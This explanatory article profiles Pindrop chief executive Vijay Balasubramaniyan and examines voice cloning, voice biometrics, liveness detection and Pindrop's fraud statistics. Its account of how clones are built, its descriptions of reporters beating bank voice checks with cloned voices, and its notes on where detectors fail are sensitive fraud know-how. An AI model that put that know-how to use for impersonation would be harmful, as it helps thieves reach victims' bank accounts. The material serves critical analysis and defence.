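# Vijay Balasubramaniyan on voice cloning, voice authentication and AI regulation

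## Balasubramaniyan, Pindrop and the spread of voice cloning

Vijay Balasubramaniyan is a computer scientist and co-founder and chief executive of Pindrop, an Atlanta company that sells caller authentication and deepfake detection to banks, insurers, retailers and other large organisations. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to pass as real. Pindrop is most concerned with deepfakes made by voice cloning, in which AI uses a recording of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them. Balasubramaniyan has argued publicly that a voice can remain one part of proving identity despite cloning, that software can tell cloned speech from human speech, and that AI companies, phone carriers and lawmakers must share the work of stopping misuse.

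### From phone fraud to deepfakes

Balasubramaniyan worked in engineering and research at Google, Siemens, IBM Research and Intel, and wrote a doctoral thesis on telecommunications security at the Georgia Institute of Technology, according to USENIX's conference biography, *Vijay Balasubramaniyan, CEO and Founder, Pindrop*. Pindrop grew out of that doctoral research. He invented "phone printing" in 2010 and the company launched in 2011, according to the notes to *Vijay Balasubramaniyan, Co-Founder of Pindrop*, a 2024 episode of the podcast AI and the Future of Work. Phone printing recognises a call by the small marks that the handset, network and compression leave in the audio, so it doesn't require knowing what the customer sounds like. For example, a call that displays a customer's Ohio mobile number but carries the marks of an internet line abroad warrants further checks.

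Checking the speaker's voice became a large part of Pindrop's business. Lashinsky (2017) wrote in the Fortune article *This Startup Is Using AI in Call Centers To Catch Crooks* that the company had 330 employees and $122 million from investors, and that its software spared callers some of the usual security questions. Balasubramaniyan told the US Senate in 2023 that Pindrop had also worked on deepfake detection for eight years, but the company did not release its detector as a separate product, Pindrop Pulse, until February 2024.

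In a spring interview, ION Analytics' *Pindrop could step up acquisitions in agentic security* (2026), Balasubramaniyan said the deepfake line had done more business in its first 18 months than the company's first product did in five years. He put revenue "well north" of $100 million and staff at more than 300, roughly the same headcount as in 2017. He would like to take the company public, which he thinks needs $400 million in annual recurring revenue and another four to five years.

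Pindrop has a commercial interest in nearly everything its chief executive says about voice cloning. It sells both voice authentication and a detector meant to protect it from cloned voices. Biometric Update's *Zoom expands Pindrop deepfake detection to customer service* reported in March 2026 that Zoom had added both to its customer-service platform. Fear of cloning helps sell both products, as long as buyers believe the detector works. Balasubramaniyan says he is one of Pindrop's largest shareholders. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has backed Pindrop since 2013, hosted a long interview with him in 2024. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, praised the platform's "standout accuracy" to Forbes, and Biometric Update's *Pindrop surpasses $100M in annual recurring revenue, kicks off BU podcast* repeated the remark in April 2025.

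### How a clone is made and what a voiceprint check measures

To build a cloning system, engineers first train a model on recordings of many speakers, from which it learns how speech varies between people. The system then converts a recording of the target into a numerical description of that voice. An acoustic model combines this description with typed text to produce a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A vocoder turns the spectrogram into audible speech. The target's recording can be short because the model has already learned the general patterns of human speech.

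Balasubramaniyan's estimate of how much audio is needed to clone a voice has fallen. In 2020 he said that five minutes would give a fairly realistic clone and five hours one that could deceive the closest listener, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop CEO demonstrates audio deepfake and discusses biometric fraud prevention at RSA* (2020). By December 2023 he was telling senators that three seconds was enough. Neither figure came with a measured standard of quality, so the fall from minutes to seconds is only a rough guide.

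Pindrop's *2025 Voice Intelligence and Security Report* lists cloning as one of several kinds of voice manipulation that can disguise a caller. Text-to-speech software can read written text aloud in a stock voice rather than a particular person's. Voice-changing software can alter a speaker's pitch, tone or accent during the call. A fraudster can also replay a recording of the victim, which takes no AI.

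Voice cloning threatens voice biometrics. A customer enrols by speaking, and software turns the speech into a mathematical model called a voiceprint. On a later call, the software scores how closely the new speech resembles that model, and the bank decides how high a score is enough. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine customers who have a cold or a bad line. A good clone reproduces many of the features that a voiceprint records, so the bank cannot tell from a high score alone whether the customer is speaking.

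Liveness detection addresses that gap by testing whether speech comes from a live human or a machine, whoever the speaker is. In *Statement of Vijay A. Balasubramaniyan*, his written submission to the Senate, Balasubramaniyan (2023) summarized liveness detection as asking "Is it a real human?" and voice authentication as asking "Is it the right human?" Liveness detection looks for signs of synthesis such as oddly uniform pauses, distortions in the spectrum and artifacts typical of a vocoder. Even a poor phone line carries 8,000 samples of sound per second, so software has a lot to examine.

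His illustration was a well-known fake video of Barack Obama in which the face was synthetic but the comedian Jordan Peele supplied the voice. A liveness test should flag the face. It should pass the voice, since Peele is human, and there only a voiceprint check would reveal that the speaker was not Obama. On the telephone the combinations look like this, if both tests work as intended:

| Who or what is on the line | Voiceprint check | Liveness detection |
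|---|---|---|
| The customer | Match | Live human |
| A human impostor | No match | Live human |
| A clone of the customer's voice | Possible match | Machine |
| A replayed recording of the customer | Possible match | Not live |
| The customer's own AI assistant, in a stock voice | No match | Machine |

The last row is already a practical problem. Pindrop reports that virtual assistants call companies on their users' behalf to ask for things like account closures, and that some people with disabilities speak through a cloned voice. A machine on the line therefore does not prove fraud. A caller can also pass both checks, as a human and as the right person, and still be dishonest. About 10% of the fraud calls in Pindrop's data come from real account holders who misrepresent themselves for gain.

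### Public statements, 2017 to 2026

Balasubramaniyan has long used demonstrations to make his case. In December 2017 he opened a staff question-and-answer session with the journalist Lashinsky by playing a synthetic version of Lashinsky's voice, which his engineers had built from YouTube recordings. Lashinsky found it imperfect but recognisable. At RSA 2020, the security industry's annual conference in San Francisco, Balasubramaniyan produced a fake of Donald Trump's voice in under a minute. He was fairly measured about the danger then. There were a handful of known cases of deepfake audio fraud, with losses of around $17 million, and Biometric Update noted that deepfakes still made up a small percentage of phone fraud.

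On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held the eighth of their closed-door "AI Insight Forums", titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The guest list in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, and Casado of Andreessen Horowitz. Participants could submit statements of up to five pages beforehand. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that humanity should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, warned instead against "AI doomerism", which he thought could frighten lawmakers into rules that stifle innovation.

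Balasubramaniyan's statement took neither side of that dispute and dealt with a crime already under way. He wrote that, among all the potential risks of generative AI, deepfakes could do the most significant harm because they have "the potential to break all online trust". He warned that businesses would come to distrust their customers, readers the news, and people one another whenever they met at a distance. He cited an estimate by the consultancy KPMG that deepfake videos online were increasing by 900% a year, a Pindrop survey in which more than 90% of US consumers voiced concern, and scams that use a relative's cloned voice to beg for money, with average losses of $11,000 per family. Those figures suggest a serious and growing problem, but he cited no comparison with other risks of AI, so his boldest claim, that deepfakes could do the most harm, went unsupported. He also made five recommendations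 to Congress, on matters such as testing standards and watermarks.

In 2024 Balasubramaniyan gave several interviews after Pindrop identified the text-to-speech engine behind a fake robocall in Joe Biden's voice. Biometric Update's *Pindrop claims up to 99% accuracy detecting synthetic voice fraud* quotes him as saying "We need good AI to beat bad AI" when the company published its annual fraud report that year. His tone was sharper in June 2025, when he said voice fraud was "no longer a future threat" and was growing at a rate nobody could have predicted, according to Speech Technology's *Voice Deepfake Fraud Surged 1300 Percent*.

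By spring 2026 the subject had widened from telephone calls to job interviews and AI agents. Balasubramaniyan told ION Analytics that one in six job candidates is fake. He said North Koreans made up one in 47 applicants for US jobs, largely in IT, in the first three months of 2026, up from one in 343 in 2025. The interview includes no method for either number. He also said "We solve the entire identity problem in an agentic world," setting Pindrop apart from younger rivals that detect only deepfakes.

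### What Pindrop counts, forecasts and asks

Pindrop produces its figures on the threat in three very different ways. It counts fraud in the calls it handles for customers, forecasts the next year's rate, and surveys security managers. Press coverage tends not to distinguish between the resulting figures.

The widely quoted figure from 2024 that one in every 730 calls to a contact centre is fraudulent was a forecast. Pindrop gave it in a press release as the rate expected by the end of that year, up about 4% from the counted rate of one in 756 in 2023. A year later, the company reported that the counted rate for 2024 was one in 599, 26% higher than in 2023.

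The counts come from fraud and call volumes at 79 Pindrop customers. The rate fell from one in 1,049 calls in 2020 to a low of one in 1,199 in 2021, then doubled by 2024. But an earlier Pindrop report, which Security Magazine summarised, put the 2018 rate at one in 685, so the rate of one in 730 that sounded alarming in 2024 would have been an improvement on 2018.

The overall fraud rate also depends on the mix of customers. In 2024 the rate was one in 127 calls at retailers, one in 650 at banks and one in 4,359 at insurers. Fraud doubled at retailers that year and rose by 8% at banks and 19% at insurers, while it fell at credit unions and brokerages. Much of the 26% overall rise must therefore come from retail, either because fraud there grew or because retailers supplied a larger share of the calls. A typical retail case is a bogus refund of $100 to $250, which is far less serious than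 the emptied bank account that the headline rate brings to mind.

Most of this fraud also does not involve cloned voices. Pindrop found that machine-generated voices, a category that includes replayed recordings, accounted for 0.90% of confirmed fraud in 2024 and nearly 2% in the last quarter. At the overall fraud rate of one call in 599, the yearly share implies about one confirmed machine-voice fraud in 66,000 calls, though this estimate is rough because the two rates come from different sets of calls. The software flags far more calls than are confirmed as fraud. It marked 0.94% of 130 million calls in 2024 as "non-live". About two thirds of those were replays, and the company concedes that a television in the background can trigger a flag. Some fraud goes unnoticed, so the confirmed figures are a minimum.

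The 1,300% rise that Balasubramaniyan called staggering in 2025 started from a small base. Deepfake attacks went from one every two days to seven a day, in data covering more than 1.2 billion calls. Speech Technology gave the starting point as one a month, which would make the rise more than 20,000%. Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) later gave the growth in deepfake attacks during 2024 as 880%, citing the 2025 report.

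Pindrop had forecast that deepfake fraud would grow by 162% in 2025. *The Year Trust Broke* instead reported a 1,210% rise in "AI fraud", based on internal data and without the number of cases at the start or end of the period. If the figure was based on the same daily tally, seven attacks a day would have become about ninety. Sarosh Shahbuddin, a product director at Pindrop, attributed the rise to faster speech systems, several of which cut their reply time during 2025 to 1.2 seconds or less, short enough that listeners stop noticing a delay. That is plausible, but Pindrop may also have broadened what it counts as AI fraud. Its examples include more than 15,000 calls to one healthcare provider in which its researchers heard no text-to-speech artefacts and inferred a bot from the "programming-style" commands. It is unclear whether the 1,210% figure includes those calls.

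Pindrop predicted that contact-centre fraud of all kinds would grow 8% in 2025, to one call in 584. It measured that growth from a 2024 rate of one in 629, but the same report elsewhere gives the actual 2024 rate as one in 599, which would make the predicted growth less than 3%.

The newest figures come from Pindrop's Deepfake Readiness Index, a survey of just over 250 US security leaders published on 28 September 2026. Palmer (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*, reports that 74% had encountered a suspected deepfake attack in the previous 12 months, and that one in four of those put the cost of a single incident above $1 million. The costs include remediation and staff time as well as stolen money. The million-dollar finding rests on estimates from only about 46 respondents (a quarter of 74% of 250).

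The survey also relies heavily on "suspected" deepfakes. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* that only 10% of respondents said their organisations had purpose-built defences, so it is unclear how the rest established that a strange call or video was synthetic. However, 74% of respondents expected defences to improve faster than attacks.

A 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner offers a partial check on Pindrop's figures. *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) reports that 43% had experienced at least one deepfake incident on an audio call and 37% on a video call. Depending on how much those groups overlap, between 43% and 80% had experienced at least one of the two. Pindrop's 74%, which is from a year later and includes suspected incidents, falls towards the top of that range.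 Gartner's results make it credible that such incidents are common among large organisations, but they provide no evidence for the million-dollar losses.

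## Whether a voice can still prove who is calling

In February 2023 the reporter Joseph Cox phoned Lloyds Bank in Britain and got into their own account by playing clips of a cloned voice from a laptop instead of speaking. The voice was made with a free service from the AI-voice company ElevenLabs. The bank's automated line asked for a date of birth and then for the phrase "My voice is my password". It accepted the clone and gave access to the account's balances and a list of recent transactions. Cox wrote in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* that several earlier attempts had failed.

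Lloyds replied that its Voice ID service was optional, safer than "traditional knowledge-based authentication methods" and part of a layered approach. It said it was deploying countermeasures against synthetic voices but knew of no case in which criminals had used one to defraud its customers. It credited Voice ID with a significant drop in phone-banking fraud. Cox partly agreed, reasoning that because such attacks were rare, most customers were probably better off with the service, though perhaps not public figures, whose recorded voices are easy to find.

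Nuance Communications, not Pindrop, supplied the voice-matching system to Lloyds and its sister banks Halifax and Bank of Scotland, according to Biometric Update's *Lloyds Banking Group deploys Nuance voice biometrics*. Lloyds had separately announced in 2016 that it would adopt Pindrop's phone printing, as IBTimes UK's *Lloyds Bank gives fraudsters the 'audio fingerprint'* reported. It is unclear whether the bank still used phone printing in 2023. Even if it did, a check on the phone and the line would probably not have stopped a genuine customer calling from a familiar phone. Balasubramaniyan seems never to have commented publicly on the Lloyds test, and his Senate statement ten months later does not mention it.

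In a later BBC test, a clone of the reporter's voice, made from a radio interview, also passed the voice checks at two more banks, Santander and Halifax. It still worked when played through an ordinary iPad speaker. However, Vahl notes in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* that the calls came from the phone number registered with the bank, so a thief would have needed the phone as well. The Halifax result is awkward for its owner, Lloyds Banking Group, which had already promised countermeasures.

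The Wall Street Journal and Vice experiments prompted Sherrod Brown, then chair of the Senate Banking Committee, to question six large US banks, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*. In his letter to TD Bank, published by the committee, Brown noted that a BBC reporter's twin brother had fooled a bank's voice check in 2017 by mimicking the reporter. In July 2023, Democratic senators complained that financial institutions had no "uniform and robust approach" to AI-driven threats, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Democratic senators urge CFPB to look at risks created by voice cloning*.

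These tests show that a clone can beat a bank's voice match. They are weak evidence of how often criminals succeed, because the reporters knew their own personal details and could retry as often as they liked.

### The argument for keeping voice

In his Senate statement, Balasubramaniyan answered what he called "a lot of talk about the death of biometrics". Put together with Pindrop's other publications, his defence has three premises:

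1. No single authentication factor was ever enough. A factor is one kind of evidence of identity: something the customer knows, something the customer owns, or a bodily trait such as the voice.
2. A clone can defeat the voice match, but not a liveness test placed before it.
3. The usual alternatives, above all security questions, are weak because criminals already hold the answers.

He concludes that banks should keep voice as one factor alongside the caller's device, the call's path through the phone network and the caller's behaviour. This applies defence in depth, the practice of using several independent safeguards so that the failure of one does not let an attacker through.

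His example was the 2023 hack of the casino company MGM, which he attributed to attackers harvesting credentials over the phone. He wrote that "a biometric defense would have protected the account". That is possible, but it depends on three assumptions that his statement does not support: that the impersonated employee had enrolled a voiceprint, that staff would have refused a caller who failed the check, and that the attackers would not have switched to a cloned voice.

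### Altman's warning and Pindrop's reply

The best-known criticism of voice authentication came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, at a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025. He said it was "a crazy thing to still be doing" for banks to accept a voiceprint to authenticate large transfers, and added, "AI has fully defeated that." *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes his remarks at length, and they include no test results.

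OpenAI had already taken this position in 2024, when it previewed its own cloning tool, Voice Engine, and encouraged "phasing out voice-based authentication" for bank accounts (Mitchell, 2024, *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication*). Altman also has a commercial interest in the matter. Biometric Update's *Altman denounces voice, face biometrics, prophecies ‘intelligence too cheap to meter’* points to his World ID project, which scans someone's iris to establish that they are a unique person.

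Pindrop responded two days later with *AI Has Broken Trust. Here's How We're Rebuilding It* (Shahbuddin, 2025), an article by its product director, Sarosh Shahbuddin, with contributions from its head of research, Elie Khoury. Shahbuddin said Altman was right, but blamed reliance on a single factor rather than voice biometrics itself. The article lists two decades of standards that recommend or require more than one factor, including 2021 guidance in which US bank regulators called single-factor authentication inadequate for high-risk transactions. In Shahbuddin's view, AI had changed the order of the checks, and a bank should now establish that a caller is human before checking who the caller is.

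Shahbuddin also described a study that Pindrop published in 2014. Its researchers took a voice-matching system with an error rate of 1.75% under normal conditions and attacked it with software that converts one person's voice into another's. Between 6% and 15% of the attacks succeeded. The article calls this a six-to-eight-fold jump, but its figures put the success rate at between three and nine times the normal error rate. Pindrop therefore knew long before cloning tools became cheap that a voice match needed protection.

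Altman and Balasubramaniyan disagree less than the headlines suggested. Altman was attacking banks that move money after hearing a spoken phrase, and nobody at Pindrop defends that. Both sides agree that one factor is never enough, but this doesn't establish Balasubramaniyan's conclusion that voice should be one of several. He also needs to show that a voice match adds something the other checks lack.

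### What a voice match still adds

According to Biometric Update's article on Pindrop's 2024 fraud report, Pindrop's voice biometrics alone identified 88% of deepfakes, its liveness detection alone identified 98.3%, and liveness detection combined with several other factors identified 99.2%. The article gives no test conditions, such as which speech generators Pindrop used or how clean the audio was.

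If the 88% is even roughly right, "fully defeated" was an exaggeration when Pindrop published it. Cox's failed attempts also suggest this. But attackers can try again, as Cox did. The last column below shows the chance that at least one of five clones gets through, assuming for simplicity that the attempts are independent.

| Check | Deepfakes caught | Missed per 1,000 | Chance that one of five gets through |
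|---|---|---|---|
| Voice biometrics alone | 88% | 120 | 47% |
| Liveness detection alone | 98.3% | 17 | 8% |
| Liveness with several factors | 99.2% | 8 | 4% |

If a bank relied on the voice match alone and allowed five tries, an attacker with a cloned voice would have a roughly even chance of getting through. These figures are only rough guides because real attempts are not independent. A poor clone may fail every time, and an attacker may improve it between calls. The 88% figure is also more than two years old, and speech generators have improved since.

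If the voice match and the liveness test failed independently, a clone would get past both about 0.2% of the time (12% of 1.7%), so together they would catch 99.8%. Pindrop reports 99.2%, which means four times as many misses. Pindrop may have used different test sets or thresholds. But the clones that beat one check may well be the ones most likely to beat the other, since both checks analyse the same audio. A check on the caller's device doesn't have that weakness.

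Balasubramaniyan has sometimes described the voice as harder to copy than Pindrop's own figures suggest. In the Washington Examiner's *AI startup aims to combat deepfake fraud through voice authentication* (2023), he said that some elements of a person's speech can be replicated only by the "shape of your entire vocal tract". If that were strictly true, and a voice match measured those elements, no clone would pass one, but about one in eight does by Pindrop's count.

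The better argument for a voice match is that most impostors, on Pindrop's own count, still use their own voices, and a voiceprint check can catch them. It can also catch a synthetic voice that doesn't closely imitate the customer's. In Tech Brew's *Deepfakes and synthetic voices are coming for financial institutions*, Balasubramaniyan described attackers who impersonated a customer, a Latin American woman, using a synthetic voice with a suitable accent. The call-centre agent noticed nothing, but the voice was not a clone of hers and should have failed a comparison with her voiceprint.

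Cases like that may be more typical than the press tests. Balasubramaniyan told the New York Times in 2023 that most of the fake-voice attacks Pindrop had seen targeted credit card call centres, where human agents take the calls, according to The Trusted Professional's *AI-Generated Voice Deepfakes Become New Tool for Fraudsters*. People recognise a voice deepfake only a little over half the time, according to Pindrop's 2024 report. Even an imperfect voice match is an improvement for an agent who would otherwise rely on their own ears.

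The second premise should therefore be split into two claims. A voice match still stops many impostors. A liveness test is meant to stop the clones that get past the voice match, but its reliability depends on how well detectors work on ordinary phone calls, which none of these bank tests measured.

### Whether the alternatives are worse

The third premise is well supported for security questions. The Trusted Professional reports that hackers obtained personal data on more than 300 million people between 2020 and 2022. The US Social Security Administration acknowledged in *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) that asking identifying questions by phone was "no longer enough to prevent fraud". About 40% of its direct-deposit fraud involved someone calling to change the bank details.

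Pindrop gives the example of a bot that phoned a US bank and answered its security questions correctly. On one occasion the bot also got past a one-time password, the short code that a bank sends to a customer to confirm a login or payment. An earlier Pindrop report, described in Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*, had rated one-time passwords as relatively weak. The case is good evidence against security questions, and it shows that a second factor can also fail. It is weaker evidence for voice biometrics, because a bot using a clone of the customer's voice might have passed that check too.

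Criminals can also talk customers into giving up a password or a code, which used to give voice a clear advantage. When Lloyds launched Voice ID, Nuance's Brett Beranek said a voice was "inherently more difficult" for a fraudster to replicate than a password was to obtain. Cloning has eroded that advantage. If three seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice, as Balasubramaniyan told the Senate, a fraudster who talks a customer into revealing a password can record enough of their voice on the same call, and the bank can replace only the password.

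The larger problem with this premise is that it compares voice ID only with security questions and passwords. Lloyds, Halifax and Santander all defended voice ID as safer than these "knowledge-based" methods, but a bank can also ask the customer to approve the call in its app, or check that the call really comes from the customer's phone. In *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025), Matt Smallman, a consultant on call-centre security, calls it "the real missed opportunity" that phone companies don't share device-level authentication data with businesses.

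Several security specialists had already reached the opposite conclusion to Balasubramaniyan. After the Lloyds test, Rachel Tobac of SocialProof Security advised organisations using voice authentication to switch to a secure method, such as multi-factor authentication, as soon as possible. In IT Brew's *Voice generation AI blows through bank’s voice ID security* (2023), Rick McElroy of VMware Carbon Black and Lisa O'Connor of Accenture advised treating voice authentication as a dead technology. O'Connor said it could serve as one factor, but thought companies should phase it out because the means to beat it were so easy to get. She also doubted that an arms race between cloning and detection was a good use of security budgets. Her objection is harder for Pindrop to answer than Altman's, because she accepts the layered model and still considers voice a poor choice of layer.

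NIST, the US standards institute, went further in its 2025 guidelines on digital identity. They permit biometrics only with a physical authenticator, a device the user has, and they rule out voice comparison, which "SHALL NOT be used". The guidelines do not bind private banks, but Balasubramaniyan asked Congress to put NIST in charge of testing standards for deepfake detection, so its refusal to accept voice even as a second factor carries some weight.

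### Whether a birth date counts as a second layer

Lloyds described its security as layered, and its automated line did check both something the customer knows, a date of birth, and a bodily trait, the voice. But the date of birth gave little protection once a clone had beaten the voice match. As Cox pointed out, data breaches, data brokers and people's own posts make birth dates readily available. The two checks also aren't independent, because someone with a public profile is likely to have both a birthday and hours of speech online.

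Santander's arrangement is better. According to FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever*, it combines the voice check with the customer's registered phone number, and the two replace the security numbers that callers used to key in. A phone is something the customer owns, and a recording from the internet does not help an attacker steal it. But the protection depends on the bank spotting calls that merely display the customer's number, as phone printing is meant to do. Pindrop's *FFIEC Authentication Guidance* (2025) counts the company's analysis of the caller's device as "Something You Have".

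Banks also have security checks after the voice check. Santander said it applied additional checks depending on what the caller asked for, and neither Cox nor Vahl reported moving any money. But a list of recent transactions is itself useful to a fraudster. Vahl's programme had heard from a woman who trusted a fraudster posing as her bank because he knew about transactions on her account. A bank that applies its stronger checks only to payments may therefore give a criminal the information he needs to persuade the customer to make one.

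### What banks do in 2026

Banks have kept using voice ID since the demonstrations. In late 2026 Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* page still offered the service with the same passphrase that Cox's clone had spoken, and still told customers that "only you will be able to access" account information with their voice. The same page advises people who speak through a synthesiser not to enrol, because some synthesisers share a voice. In early 2026 Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service rejected a complaint from a customer of first direct, part of HSBC, who had failed its voice check on a poor line. The decision, *DRN-5929733*, describes Voice ID as something that "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". That was wrong about imitation, as the Lloyds test had shown three years earlier.

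Some of the largest suppliers have withdrawn their voice biometrics products. Amazon stopped supporting its product in May 2026 and recommended Pindrop to its customers, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025). Google removed its own product from its website in 2025. Smallman attributed the two departures partly to the growing risk to a supplier's reputation if a synthetic voice got through, and partly to the products' lack of the synthetic-speech detection that top banks need. Microsoft, which bought Nuance in 2022, seemed to be leaving the market too, but its *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) then announced a new voice biometrics feature for release that September.

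The trend among banks is towards the layered approach that Balasubramaniyan recommends. In *The voice fraud threat to banking*, Goldstein and Sattar (2026) report that institutions are looking at combining voice with behaviour and transaction details, partly because detectors lose accuracy on everyday phone audio. Both work for a company that sells fraud intelligence to banks, so they too have an interest in that approach.

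Smaller institutions are still adopting voice ID for convenience. Piedmont Advantage Credit Union, an American lender, told members in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* that from the beginning of 2026 their voice would verify them "in seconds", instead of security questions or a password. If the credit union checks nothing else in the background, it has replaced one weak factor with another, an arrangement that both Altman and Pindrop condemn.

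## Whether software can tell a cloned voice from a human one

Balasubramaniyan's defence of voice authentication depends on liveness detection catching the clones that a voice match lets through. He and colleagues at Pindrop say that people cannot reliably tell a cloned voice from a human one by ear, so "good AI" has to catch "bad AI". Sumant Mauskar, a senior vice president at the company, said that people detect audio deepfakes only 35% of the time (Fisher, 2026, *Pindrop Takes on AI Voice Deepfakes*).

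People did better in the largest listening study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). In an online game, 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments on real clips and on fakes from 138 speech systems. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes, only slightly below the 72.9% in a similar study from 2021. But they were more suspicious of real clips, accepting only 64.1% as real, down from 72.7%.

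A detector that ran alongside the game got 94.5% right, so software has a clear advantage. It may have trained on some of the same generators, though, and Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells both synthetic voices and a detector. On the other hand, players could replay each clip and learned the answer after every round, which a call-centre agent can't do. Fakes from commercial services were also harder to spot, at 61.3%. The claim that "people cannot hear it" is an exaggeration, but no bank should rely on its agents to detect cloned voices by ear.

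### Why a machine might hear more

In his Senate statement, Balasubramaniyan argued that every deepfake generator leaves patterns that differ from natural speech, even if no listener notices them. As part of his explanation, he told Contreras in *Imitation Game Over?* that humans developed an overbite after they began eating soft food, and with it particular ways of channelling noise through the mouth. He says generators struggle to copy fricatives, the noisy consonants such as "s" and "f". Amit Gupta, Pindrop's head of product, told NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* (2024) that the software also works out what vocal tract could have produced a sound. The company nicknamed one fraudster "Giraffe Man" because the audio would have required a seven-foot neck.

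The other reason is that a phone line's 8,000 samples per second provide a lot of evidence. As he told Contreras, "there are 8,000 times a machine can get it wrong". This overstates the advantage, because a sound wave changes smoothly and neighbouring samples are too closely related to count as 8,000 separate tests.

A rate of 8,000 samples per second is also too low to represent frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where much of the hiss of an "s" lies. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) notes that successful detectors often rely on vocoder artefacts above 8,000 hertz, which phone compression discards. A phone call therefore gives a detector less evidence than a clean recording does.

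### The five tenets

Balasubramaniyan told the Senate that an effective detector must meet five requirements, which he called tenets:

1. It works in real time, because a delay of a few seconds can be enough for a payment to go through or a false political message to spread.
2. It assesses a recording continuously, so that it can catch a few fake words inside a genuine speech. His example was a Senate hearing that Richard Blumenthal opened in their own voice before switching to a deepfake of it. Pindrop scored the audio in three-second pieces.
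3. It withstands noise, echo and compression, as well as deliberate attempts to fool it.
4. It explains its decisions, for example by naming the kind of deepfake or the engine behind it.
5. It detects "zero-day" deepfakes, meaning those from generators it has never encountered.

The fifth is the hardest to meet, because the attacker chooses the generator. In the statement, Pindrop reported its own accuracy as over 99% in general and 90% on unseen generators. If those are rates of fakes caught, a criminal with a new generator would get through about ten times as often. Balasubramaniyan answers that generators are assembled from many components, so a new one usually shares parts with earlier ones.

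None of the tenets sets a limit on false alarms. The statement mentions the trade-off between accepting fakes and rejecting real people only briefly, under explainability.

### The Biden robocall

Shortly before New Hampshire's primary on 23 January 2024, a robocall in a voice like Joe Biden's urged Democrats not to vote in it. NBC News reported that it was nearly impossible to identify the program that had made the audio. Two days after the vote, Balasubramaniyan (2024) named a program in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*.

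Pindrop's software first removed silence, noise and music from the 39-second clip. It then reduced the audio to 8,000 samples per second, so the result would not depend on detail that a phone line cannot carry. The company split the clip into 155 quarter-second segments and gave each a liveness score from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). The scores fell below the threshold of 0.3 after the first two seconds and stayed there.

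To identify the engine, Pindrop used what it calls a fakeprint, a list of numbers that summarises the traces a speech generator has left in a recording. A neural network produces the fakeprint from measurements of the sound's frequencies and timing. Every fakeprint has the same mathematical length, so software can compare two by the angle between them. Pindrop compared the robocall with 122 text-to-speech engines and found a 99% likelihood that it came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components". ElevenLabs' own classifier then gave an 84% probability that the company's software had generated the audio.

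Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, later confirmed Pindrop's finding and said the fake had taken under 20 minutes and cost $1, according to Tuquero (2024) in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*. Pindrop's result was an achievement. That January, Biometric Update reported that vendors of detection software disagreed on whether the voice was AI at all.

The 84% score adds little evidence, because the same ElevenLabs classifier returned 2%, or "very unlikely", when Tuquero tested the robocall in March using a copy from the state attorney general's office. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, said that file compression can destroy the traces such tools look for, and the two copies may have differed.

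The analysis also offers weak support for the theory about fricatives. Balasubramaniyan reported strong artefacts in phrases full of fricatives and in phrases Biden had probably never said, such as the instruction to press two to be removed from future calls. Artefacts were weak in "What a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's. But the instruction is also full of fricatives and the malarkey line has few, so one clip cannot show whether the sounds or Biden's familiarity with the words made the difference.

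Identifying the engine that generated a voice also depends on having samples from that engine. Tim Male of Reality Defender, a rival of Pindrop, cites 2025 research in which systems identified the generator about 95% of the time if it was in their reference set and about 45% of the time if it was not (Male (2026), in *Agentic AI bots aren't the enemy*). Pindrop already had samples from 122 engines, including ElevenLabs.

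### Independent tests

NPR tested three commercial detectors in spring 2024 on 84 clips of five to eight seconds. About half were snippets of real radio stories by three reporters, and the rest were clones of the same reporters saying the same words. Pindrop got all but three right. AI or Not got about half wrong, and AI Voice Detector got 20 wrong. AI Voice Detector then changed its thresholds, which cut its errors to five but left 32 clips "inconclusive".

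Pindrop's result is good, but the test was small, and NPR called it anecdotal. With three errors in 84 clips, the true error rate on similar clips could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. NPR did not report whether the errors were missed fakes or false alarms. All the clones came from one company, PlayHT, and the recordings were far cleaner than a phone call.

That March, V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told Tuquero that "you cannot rely on audio deepfake detectors today". Subrahmanian's group had tested 14 off-the-shelf or free tools. The results were unpublished and Tuquero's article does not list the tools, so it is unclear whether the warning applies to Pindrop, which sells only to businesses. NPR's results suggest that detectors differ too much to be judged as a group.

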